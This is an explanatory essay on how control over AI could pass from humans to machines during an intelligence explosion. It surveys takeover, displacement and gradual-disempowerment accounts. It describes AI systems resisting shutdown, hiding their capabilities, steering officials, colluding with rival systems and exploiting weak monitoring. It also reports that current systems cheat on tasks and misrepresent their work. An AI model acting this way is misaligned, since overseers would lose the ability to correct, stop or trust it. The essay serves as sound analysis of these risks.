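# How control could pass from human designers to automated systems in an intelligence explosion

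## What control means, and where the idea of an intelligence explosion came from

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The phrase comes from a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, and for most of the time since then writers used it to speculate about a distant future. The idea has become a practical matter because the leading AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones. If machines come to do most of that work, the people who do it today could lose the ability to decide what the machines become and do. Writers disagree about whether and how that might happen, partly because "control" can mean two different things.

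### The feedback loop

Research on AI is mostly computer work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides the work between research scientists, who think up hypotheses, design experiments and interpret odd results, and research engineers, who write the code, watch the experiments for crashes and fix bugs. A system that can write code and read the output can take over some of this work. Such a system is usually an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with tools, for instance by running code or making purchases, whereas a simple chatbot only returns text.

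Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems that are good at research enlarge a company's research workforce, much as hiring more people or speeding up its staff would. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that its computing hardware could sustain the equivalent of millions once AI systems match experts at roughly today's running costs. They concentrate on software because a better program can be used in the research almost at once, while better chips require factories that take years to build.

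Feedback alone does not make an explosion. Better chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades without causing one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains the difference with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. A hundred neutrons lead to 100*k*, then 100*k*², and so on, so the reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count rose this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. With the same *k* but no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

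Yudkowsky offers the pile as a simple case to start from and says he is not arguing by analogy. He asks what the corresponding number would be for thought, meaning how much extra ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. If the return is low, the process fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, growth is steady and exponential, like the world economy's but perhaps much faster, and people would have some chance to react. Only a high return on a short timescale produces the explosion.

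Chan and colleagues list several things that could hold the return down: diminishing returns as researchers use up the easy discoveries; shortages of computing power for experiments and of data for training; tasks that are hard to automate; and steps that take a long time however clever the researcher, such as training runs that can last three months or more. They judge that AI research could overcome these frictions, though they describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed. They also judge that productivity gains so far have been too small to set off an explosion.

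It matters a great deal whether machines do all of the research or only nearly all of it, because the tasks left to people limit how fast the whole project can go. Suppose machines do nine tenths of the work instantly, but that work has to wait for people to do the other tenth at their old pace. The project then takes a tenth of the time it used to, and better machines can't shorten it further unless they take over the remaining tenth.

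The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* on the use of AI to build AI, from November 2026, distinguishes the automation of AI research from recursive self-improvement. The automation of AI research is the growing delegation of research work to AI systems. These systems already write and run code, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Recursive self-improvement is the limiting case, in which AI systems develop their successors without human intervention. Present practice is partial automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it was adding to its own software, and that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. Anthropic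 compares the remaining gap to the stages of a career. A new employee fixes the button they are told to fix, a more experienced one is given a goal and works out the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Claude could do much of the work at the first two levels but remained well behind people at choosing goals.

Opinions differ on how much this matters. Toner and colleagues report that some observers consider AI tools in a research workflow about as momentous as the digital spreadsheet was for people who had worked on paper. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, notes that reaching full automation is not a danger by itself, and that safety researchers fear its combination with rogue agents and a lack of human control. Much of the danger therefore depends on what human control consists of.

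### Control on paper and control in practice

Controlling a machine's effects means being able to set its goals, notice and correct its errors, and stop it. Fermi's team could do all three with their uranium pile. They wanted a slow, self-sustaining reaction. They drew out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time, watched the counters level off after each step, and knew in advance which step would make the count keep climbing. They shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes. They had this control because they understood uranium well and because, as Yudkowsky remarks, uranium bricks do not try to push the rod back out. A system that pursues a goal may treat a restraint as another obstacle to get around.

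That possibility is a form of misalignment, in which a system pursues ends, or uses means, that its designers did not intend and would reject. A system can be misaligned without being hostile. An agent that passes a test by finding the answer key is misaligned in its means, even if its designers asked it to pass the test. Chan and colleagues write that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. More speculatively, some participants in the Georgetown workshop worried about sophisticated systems with unwanted goals, which could arise by accident in training or be instilled deliberately by malicious people.

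Noticing such behaviour is itself a technical problem. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it functions as intended, warns that many monitoring methods are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Stopping a system is also difficult, because shutting it down can cause harm. A hospital can switch off the software that schedules its operating theatres, but if nobody there remembers how to run the timetable by hand, patients will suffer, so the hospital will tolerate a lot of bad scheduling before it does so.

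This report distinguishes formal control from effective control. Formal control is the recognised right to decide, which owners, managers, officials and voters hold. Effective control is the practical ability to set a system's goals, notice when it goes wrong, and correct or stop it without unacceptable losses. The two normally go together, but someone can have formal control without effective control.

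A wholesaler might have an AI agent that proposes orders and a company rule that a purchasing manager must approve each one before it goes out. At first the agent proposes 10 orders a day. In an eight-hour day that gives her 48 minutes for each, enough to ring the supplier and look up last year's sales. The business grows and the agent gets faster, until it proposes 10,000 orders a day and she has just under three seconds for each. The rule has not changed. Her signature has the same legal force, and she may still refuse any order.

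Now suppose that one order in a hundred is a mistake, and that she spots a mistake whenever she spends the full 48 minutes on it. Under the old workload, a mistake came up about once every ten working days, and she caught it. Under the new one, about a hundred come up each day. If she picks ten orders a day at random and spends the full 48 minutes on each, she still catches about one mistake every ten days, but she signs about 999 others in that time.

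Her sampling is still useful. After a hundred days she will have found about ten mistakes in a thousand orders, so she can estimate that the error rate is near 1% and has grounds to have the agent repaired. She can also set spending limits and write better instructions. But she no longer has any real chance of catching a single ruinous order before it goes out. Stopping the agent is also more disruptive. She used to be able to refuse all its orders for a day and place ten by telephone, but now doing so would leave ten thousand orders unplaced and her customers short of stock.

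She might have a second AI system check all 10,000. This could help a good deal, but she would then depend on the checker and need some way to check it too. AI companies already face a similar problem. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes to the company's code. The reviewer is useful, but when Anthropic tested it on past changes, it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public chatbot site. Toner and colleagues argue that people could in principle oversee AI contributions to research closely, but that researchers already struggle to understand fully what today's systems produce, and competition between companies leaves them less time to try.

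The manager has delegated decisions to a system while keeping the formal right to overrule it. This is normal for an employer, and a machine that carries out instructions more reliably than a tired clerk may increase her effective control. Delegation becomes a transfer of control when the right to overrule is no longer useful, a change that would not appear in the company's rules.

### Turing, Good and the docile machine

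The worry that machines could take control is older than the technology. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester, thought that machines would probably outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In another BBC broadcast that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), he said that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even then they should "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The option of shutting machines down was therefore part of the discussion from the beginning. Turing does not seem to have been predicting disaster. Bernardo Gonçalves, who has studied the broadcasts, reads him as a utopian who hoped machines that learned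 from their own experience would help to distribute power.

Good (1965), who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

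The first inference is sound, given the definition. The second also requires that an increase in a system's intelligence bring an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, a premise Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Without a premise like this, the improvements can dwindle. If each were half the size of the one before, their total would never exceed twice the first. This is the question of *k* again, which Good does not address when he writes "unquestionably."

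His paper is better known for its next claim, that such a machine would be the last thing people ever needed to invent, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a book extract published by Gizmodo, the writer complains that people who quote the paragraph almost always leave out the condition. Yudkowsky ends his quotation just before it. Yet the condition is the most important part of the claim, because Good wanted the machine built. In his opening sentence, he wrote that humanity's survival depends on building one early.

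Good's condition is peculiar because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, which makes their effective control depend on its good behaviour. A misaligned machine might give false instructions, and people less intelligent than the machine would have to tell them apart from the honest instructions of a docile one. The problem recurs with later machines, since Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design them all: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Even if the first machine is docile, the tenth might not be. The AI Security Institute observes of present research that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next.

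Accounts of how people could lose control disagree about whether Good's proviso can hold, and for whom. In the takeover account, it fails outright because a misaligned AI system, or several acting together, deliberately seizes control. In the displacement account, also called gradual disempowerment, competition leads to machines replacing people in economic, political and cultural roles until people have little influence left, even if no machine disobeys. In the concentration account, the machines do as they are told, and control passes from most people to the few who command them. These accounts can overlap, since a small group might command the machines for a while and then lose control of them. An opposing view is that human control could last, because people improve their means of oversight as the machines improve, or because they hand over powers by law and on terms they have chosen.

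## The takeover account: a system outgrows its makers and seizes control

People who hold the takeover account think that Good's proviso, that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it, will probably not be met, and that a single failure could be enough for humans to lose control. Their argument rests on three premises. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid correction. A system that improves itself can open a large lead over everyone else. A large lead can become a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate all rivals. If these premises are true and the leading system's goals are not the ones its designers intended, the designers lose control of the system and nobody else is strong enough to regain it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014).

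### Why a harmless goal might not be harmless

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. He described several "drives", tendencies that appear in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteract them. His clearest example comes from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, and concerns a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. This goal alone, without any fear of death or dislike of people, gives the robot a reason to stop people from unplugging it, since it can't win games without power. It also gives the robot a reason to get more computing power, which would help it win. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that money would be useful too, for chess books and tutors. The robot also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would win less at chess if someone gave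 it a different one.

Suppose the robot scores a point for each win and expects a thousand more wins if it keeps running. Its owner decides to unplug it. Resisting with a 1% chance of success would be worth ten points on average, while complying would be worth nothing. The designers could make resisting worse than complying at those odds by deducting twenty points for any attempt. They could also give the robot a goal that ends with the current game, so that it loses nothing when the owner unplugs it afterwards.

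Omohundro doubts that such measures would hold a very capable system for long, because it would treat a restraint as one more problem to solve. This is convincing when the restraint is a rule that designers add from outside, but less so when it is really part of the system's goal, since the system would then have no reason to get around it. It is unclear whether anyone can write or train such a goal without leaving gaps.

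Bostrom generalised the point by arguing that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might pursue almost anything, but that a few intermediate aims would serve nearly all final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gathering resources. He also listed exceptions. A system might change its own goals to make a promise believable, and one that faces rivals of similar strength might lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. The premise is therefore strongest for a system with long-range goals and no rivals of similar strength.

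*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a blunt recent statement of the takeover account. Its opening part leads from chapters called "Grown, Not Crafted" and "You Don't Get What You Train For" to one called "We'd Lose". The book explains why a system could have long-range goals that nobody intended. Developers adjust a modern system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different goals could produce the same scores.

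*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes one way this could happen. Developers reward their fictional system, Agent-4, mainly for completing hard tasks, and they can check its honesty only on a narrow range of questions. It learns to look honest on everything else. It ends up with several aims, including continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. A single copy does not resist being switched off, since this happens routinely in its work, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that they are very unsure about this and that researchers have reached no consensus on what goals such systems would have. The cheating and misreporting that Chan and colleagues describe in present systems show that training can produce unintended methods, but they are weaker evidence that it will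 produce unintended long-term goals.

### From a head start to a decisive advantage

Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is the effort that one more unit of improvement takes. Optimisation power grows slowly while people do the designing, but once the system does most of it, optimisation power grows with the system's own intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster if recalcitrance falls. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that in one of Bostrom's models intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

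Yudkowsky bases his expectation of a high return partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better minds apparently did not become exponentially harder to produce. People have also never been able to use the gains from their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could rewrite its software or buy more hardware. He concedes that his summary of evolution is "incredibly oversimplified".

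The speed of growth determines what a head start is worth. In *AI 2027* the leading American company is two months ahead of its Chinese rival. If both keep improving at the same steady rate, a 60-day lead gives the following advantage:

| Time for capability to double | Advantage of the leader |
|---|---|
| 20 years (roughly the world economy today) | 0.6% |
| 1 year | 12% |
| 30 days | 4 times |
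| 1 week | about 380 times |

If a leading AI project and a follower both double their capabilities every 30 days, a leader that starts four times ahead keeps that fourfold lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread belief that the gap can only grow once AI systems do the research. The ratio does widen if growth itself speeds up, because the leader reaches each faster stage first. But followers may also copy or steal the leader's work. In *AI 2027*, China stays close partly because its spies have stolen one of the American models.

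Amadori and colleagues list the ways strategists usually propose that a lead in AI research could become power over others: new weapons, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and automated industries that multiply production. Many people who accept these routes to power expect a state or company to hold the resulting advantage. According to Amadori and colleagues, they differ from people who fear extinction only in assuming that the operators can keep the system under control.

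The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence would necessarily bring greater power. In a review quoted by *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, he points out that brains had grown a great deal before humans appeared, with no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligent system to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant to a mouse. The guide suggests that people may have become powerful more by storing and passing on knowledge than by being individually clever. That is a good reason to doubt that a single isolated system could seize control through intelligence alone. It is less reassuring about AI systems in general, which could be very good at passing on knowledge because thousands of copies can share what one of them learns.

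### Bostrom's scenario

Bostrom describes the takeover in four phases, but he offers the details only as an illustration and warns against fixating on them. In the first phase, human programmers do most of the work on a system that can improve itself a little. The second phase starts when the system becomes better than the programmers at designing AI. Each improvement it makes to itself then makes it better at making further improvements, so its abilities grow rapidly.

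In the third phase, the system secretly forms a long-range plan and gathers resources, while appearing cooperative and hiding how capable it has become. In the fourth, it no longer needs secrecy and acts openly, either attacking people who could oppose it or simply building over the world they live in. The designers keep formal control until this last phase, but they lose effective control at some point in the second or third, when they can no longer tell what the system is aiming at.

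The system uses six abilities to take control: improving its own intelligence, planning, persuading people, breaking into computers, inventing technology and earning money. Bostrom calls these superpowers, a word that *Superintelligence 8* reserves for abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. A system that was good enough at improving its own intelligence could start with that ability alone and develop the others.

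Breaking into computers and inventing weapons attract the most attention, but a system could also gain power through ordinary institutions. It could use money to buy computing power, services and influence. It could recruit people to act where it cannot, and persuade whole organisations and states to adopt a policy. A system that plans well but is a mediocre researcher could get its programmers to concentrate on improving it, which they would do because it seemed the best use of their time.

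Institutions can also resist a takeover. In the reading group's discussion, one participant imagined a trading system that gathers trillions of dollars, giving its operator great power. Another replied that the world would permanently close its stock markets before it let a single actor become so dominant. That reply is reasonable if the fortune has one visible owner, because wealth is a claim that other people can stop honouring. It is less reasonable if thousands of firms share the gains, because closing the markets would then hurt everyone who would have to vote for it.

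Secret preparation makes it hard to judge a system by its record. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a cooperative system becomes strong enough to strike. Suppose that people think a system is as likely to be misaligned as not, and that an aligned system would get through a month of supervision without a serious incident 99 times in 100. If a misaligned system would do so only 50 times in 100, a clean month raises the probability that the system is aligned from 50% to 66%. If the misaligned system is patient and would get through 98 times in 100, a clean month raises it to only 50.3%. Good behaviour is informative only if a misaligned system would have behaved differently, and one that plans far ahead and has a reason to wait might not. But this reasoning can make any record compatible with the takeover account. Testing the account therefore requires other evidence,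 such as from inspecting a system's aims directly or catching it when it believes that nobody is watching.

### Strength in numbers

Bostrom's system takes control by being much cleverer than anyone else. Holden Karnofsky drops that assumption in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagines systems that can do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer, and estimates how many of them there could be.

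The number of copies could be large because training a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky draws on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training would therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or some 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and do research to make better use of it, and Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

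The result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If each needed ten times as much, there would be 30 million copies, closer to the millions that Chan and colleagues estimate for a leading company. A few million skilled workers would be a formidable organisation, but they would not rival humanity in numbers and would have to gain most of their strength afterwards.

Karnofsky expects people to supply much of that strength themselves. Using the systems is profitable, so companies put them into high-level decision-making, vehicles and robots, and armed forces put them into drones and aircraft. The systems mostly behave well and wait for a chance to act together, much as a discontented population avoids local revolts that would fail. People could still shut down the sites that house most of the servers. To survive that, the systems would need some property of their own,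 which human allies could hold for them. It would officially belong to people, so the authorities would find it hard to recognise the danger and respond.

He considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI and will keep one another in check. He replies that this would not help if the systems cooperated against people, because what would then matter is the strength of all AI systems against that of all humans. But he assumes this cooperation, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he leaves the systems' motives to later essays. The number of copies shows that such an alliance would be dangerous even without superhuman intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect one.

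### A takeover by promotion

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In the darker one, the "race" ending, the system gains power mainly because people keep giving it more to do.

By September 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. The copies do most of the company's research and handle its computer security. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but each sign has an innocent explanation, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A joint committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

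Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. The most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals get access to Agent-5, and most of them consult it for hours a day. It gives them excellent advice and gradually steers them. It could attempt a coup now, but people would probably manage to switch it off, so it works within the existing political order. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid giving Agent-5 a hypnotic power of persuasion. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many officials already want to believe it is trustworthy.

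By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, and the authorities almost always grant it. They are in the position of the purchasing manager with ten thousand orders to sign, except that the system now writes the orders, explains them and runs the checks. The American and Chinese governments, each afraid of the other's weapons, let their systems direct special economic zones exempt from the usual regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and well-paid human workers build factories to the systems' designs. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two systems negotiate a peace treaty between their countries that is really a bargain between themselves. Both give way to a successor they designed together, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

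Kokotajlo and colleagues date the loss of control much earlier than the killing. They say December 2027 is probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, even though growth is soaring and the public is optimistic. Control passes to the system without anyone seizing a ministry or a power station. Voters, owners and officials keep all their formal rights, but the system makes sure they never see a good enough reason to use them.

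A story like this is not evidence that the events are likely. It has many steps, and some could easily go the other way, as Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge by writing a second ending in which the committee slows down and people stay in control. But the story does make the takeover account less dependent on exotic technology, because for the first two years after the vote, Agent-5 needs little beyond a government that fears its rival, a company that wants to keep its lead, and a record of useful work.

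### Thorstad's doubts about growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the premise that self-improvement can open a large lead. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect accelerating growth to continue from there until machines are far beyond people. Many quantities grow explosively for a while and then level off. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated world population growth to an infinite number of people in 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

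Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the people working on them, so replacing the people with machines would not remove it. He adds that a single bottleneck, or a shortage of materials or energy, could slow the whole process.

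He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

These facts count heavily against Bostrom's steeper curves but less against the rest of the takeover account. Chip research became eighteen times less productive, yet chip capacity kept doubling for those four decades because companies kept adding money and labour. Automated research would provide a new and very large supply of labour, so the outcome depends on whether that supply grows faster than the difficulty of research, which is an empirical question. The argument from performance also depends on the choice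 of scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, in which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by about ten. A linear rise in rating therefore means an exponential rise in the odds, which may be the more relevant measure for a contest between a system and its overseers.

Other philosophers have defended a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that is better supported and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds it plausible that better software alone could keep progress accelerating. To escape its overseers' control, a system needs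 to be better than they are at the particular things that control depends on, not a thousand times more intelligent. Thorstad's evidence does not rule out such a system.

### Hanson's doubts about a single winner

The economist Robin Hanson accepts much faster growth than Thorstad does. He has predicted that machine intelligence could double the world economy in anywhere from a month to a year. He and Yudkowsky argued at length on a blog in 2008 about whether one system or many would drive the growth. In Yudkowsky's rough summary of Hanson's view, no single AI system contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, even once machines reach human level. The first such machines are expensive and do a small part of the world's thinking. As they get cheaper they do more, and everyone's progress speeds up together.

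Hanson disputes the same premise as Thorstad, but he accepts that an intelligence explosion could happen and denies that it would put one project far ahead of the others. If a project makes 1% of the advances it depends on and then doubles its own output, the total rises by only 1%. The project also has to buy chips, electricity and data from other firms and sell them something in return, and this trade spreads its gains.

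Yudkowsky's reply is that an AI system could apply its improvements to itself at once, without waiting for the rest of the economy to build new factories. It might also steal computing power it could not buy, if its goals did not forbid this. The disagreement is therefore about how much of what a project needs it can supply itself. A leading AI company now writes most of its code with its own models, which supports Yudkowsky's view, but it still depends on other firms for chips and power, which supports Hanson's. In *AI 2027*, computing power is more concentrated than Hanson suggests, though OpenBrain's share is still only a fifth of the world's supply.

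*AI 2027* accommodates much of Hanson's objection. Agent-5 gets its factories because governments waive their rules and investors pay, not because it outgrows the world economy from inside a laboratory. A system can rely on the wider economy and still come to direct it, provided that the owners of the other four fifths find its services worth having.

If the gains do spread, many capable systems will exist at once, with different owners and perhaps different goals. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* starts from such a race, with four contenders instead of one leader. A takeover would then require the systems to strike a bargain, as the American and Chinese ones do in *AI 2027*. Each would have to trust the others to keep the bargain, or find a way to check that they did. Each could instead win the confidence of the humans in charge by exposing its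 rivals' plans.

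## The displacement account: competition moves decisions to machines without a takeover

In the displacement account, control can pass to AI systems without any of them trying to seize it. Different companies and governments own the systems, and each system does roughly what its owner asks. Owners hand over one decision after another because rivals who have already done so are doing better.

### Getting what can be measured

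The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of the account in *What failure looks like* (2019). He described two processes that could lead to catastrophe more slowly than one powerful system catching its makers by surprise, which he thought unlikely.

The first arises because trial and error works best on goals that someone can score quickly. A political campaign can test thousands of messages on a voter called Bob and keep those that make him more likely to vote for Alice. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the society he wants, because no one can quickly score the result. Machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, so Christiano expects it to improve persuasion much faster than it improves understanding.

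Institutions already rely on scores of this kind. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and a system that tries enough strategies will find the second way. Investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies could also be misled. They might try to use the money to change the world and be manipulated by their advisers into thinking they had succeeded, when they had little effective control over anything.

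People would notice some of these failures and set better targets, and Christiano expects this to work for a time. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning. Repairs would then also have to come from trial and error, which again needs something easy to measure. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong. Many would be getting richer, and one could argue in good faith that the machines' goals were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

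In the second process, training produces systems that seek influence. As in the takeover account, influence would be useful for many goals, and training scores can't be used to distinguish a system that seeks it from one that is only trying to do the job. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason for hope is that training changes a system in small steps, so the system might learn roughly the right behaviour before any version is sophisticated enough to gain by pretending.

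Once some influence-seeking systems exist, ordinary caution can help them spread. If a company gives more work to systems that seem straightforward, the best way for a system to gain influence is to seem straightforward. The automated systems that check them may seek influence too. Christiano imagines influence-seeking systems providing useful services until society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures. Humans could also lose control without bloodshed, if military leaders gave an order and the machines did not carry it out.

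That ending is close to the takeover account, but the systems need not have agreed on anything beforehand. They behave well only as long as it benefits them. The first process is easier to believe, because institutions that chase targets are already familiar and only the power of the search is new.

Reversing course would become difficult well before such an ending. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared delegation on this scale to hiring 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, the employees could stop any attempt to dismiss them, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the attempt.

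### A chain of automated companies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied similar reasoning to whole companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" here means that several actors hold power.

His main story begins with software that helps managers by analyzing a company's cash flow, messages and working practices and recommending more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that use it heavily outperform their competitors, so the competitors adopt it too.

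The most automated companies can negotiate faster than any person, which makes them good trading partners for one another. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Eventually this "production web" can run without anything from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of its companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

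People benefit at first, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Then the companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and settle their accounts in digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because the test in competition law is whether consumers are better off, and they plainly are. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people's basic needs depend on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, gradually run out.

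Critch varies the story to show how little the details matter. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves instead of losing the business, and governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, while stricter ones relax their rules or decline. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever participants carry out each step. For example, if something distracts one member of a group walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and he catches up. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, so correcting or closing a single company would not stop it.

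The weakest step in Critch's story is the one from abundance to disaster. Competition explains why companies automate, but an automated company that shared its owners' aims could trade in the same web, produce just as cheaply and pay its shareholders. Critch gets to disaster by supposing that the companies' real objectives lie in "large and opaque networks of parameters", which training shaped to produce good business results. His story therefore needs some misalignment as well as competition, although no system has to plot against anyone.

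### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose out even if every AI system follows its instructions. The paper offers two reasons why economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and none of them can run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." The paper argues that people overlook this reason because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without them.

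In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and customers can afford it because someone pays for their work too. If AI replaced most labour, most wages would stop, and so would much of the spending that guides what firms produce. Strikes would also achieve little against employers that could use AI instead.

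Firms would have several reasons to go ahead anyway. They can copy a trained AI system for the cost of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings taxes and safety rules that mostly do not apply to software. Expecting automation also encourages it, because people stop learning skills they think machines will soon have.

A common reply is that people will always find some work, since trade can be profitable even with someone who is worse at everything. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but points out that employing someone costs more than their wage. Few firms would want to hire a twelve-year-old, even at a dollar an hour. Once machines are better surgeons than people, a hospital that let a person operate would look reckless.

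States depend on people for money, force and the daily work of government. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them. Its soldiers and police come from the population, so they may refuse to fire on it, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. States would depend less on people if they taxed automated firms, deployed autonomous weapons and used AI administrators, and better surveillance would make revolt harder. A government could adopt each of these changes for ordinary reasons, such as cutting costs, reducing corruption or keeping up with a neighbour that has already done so. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean.

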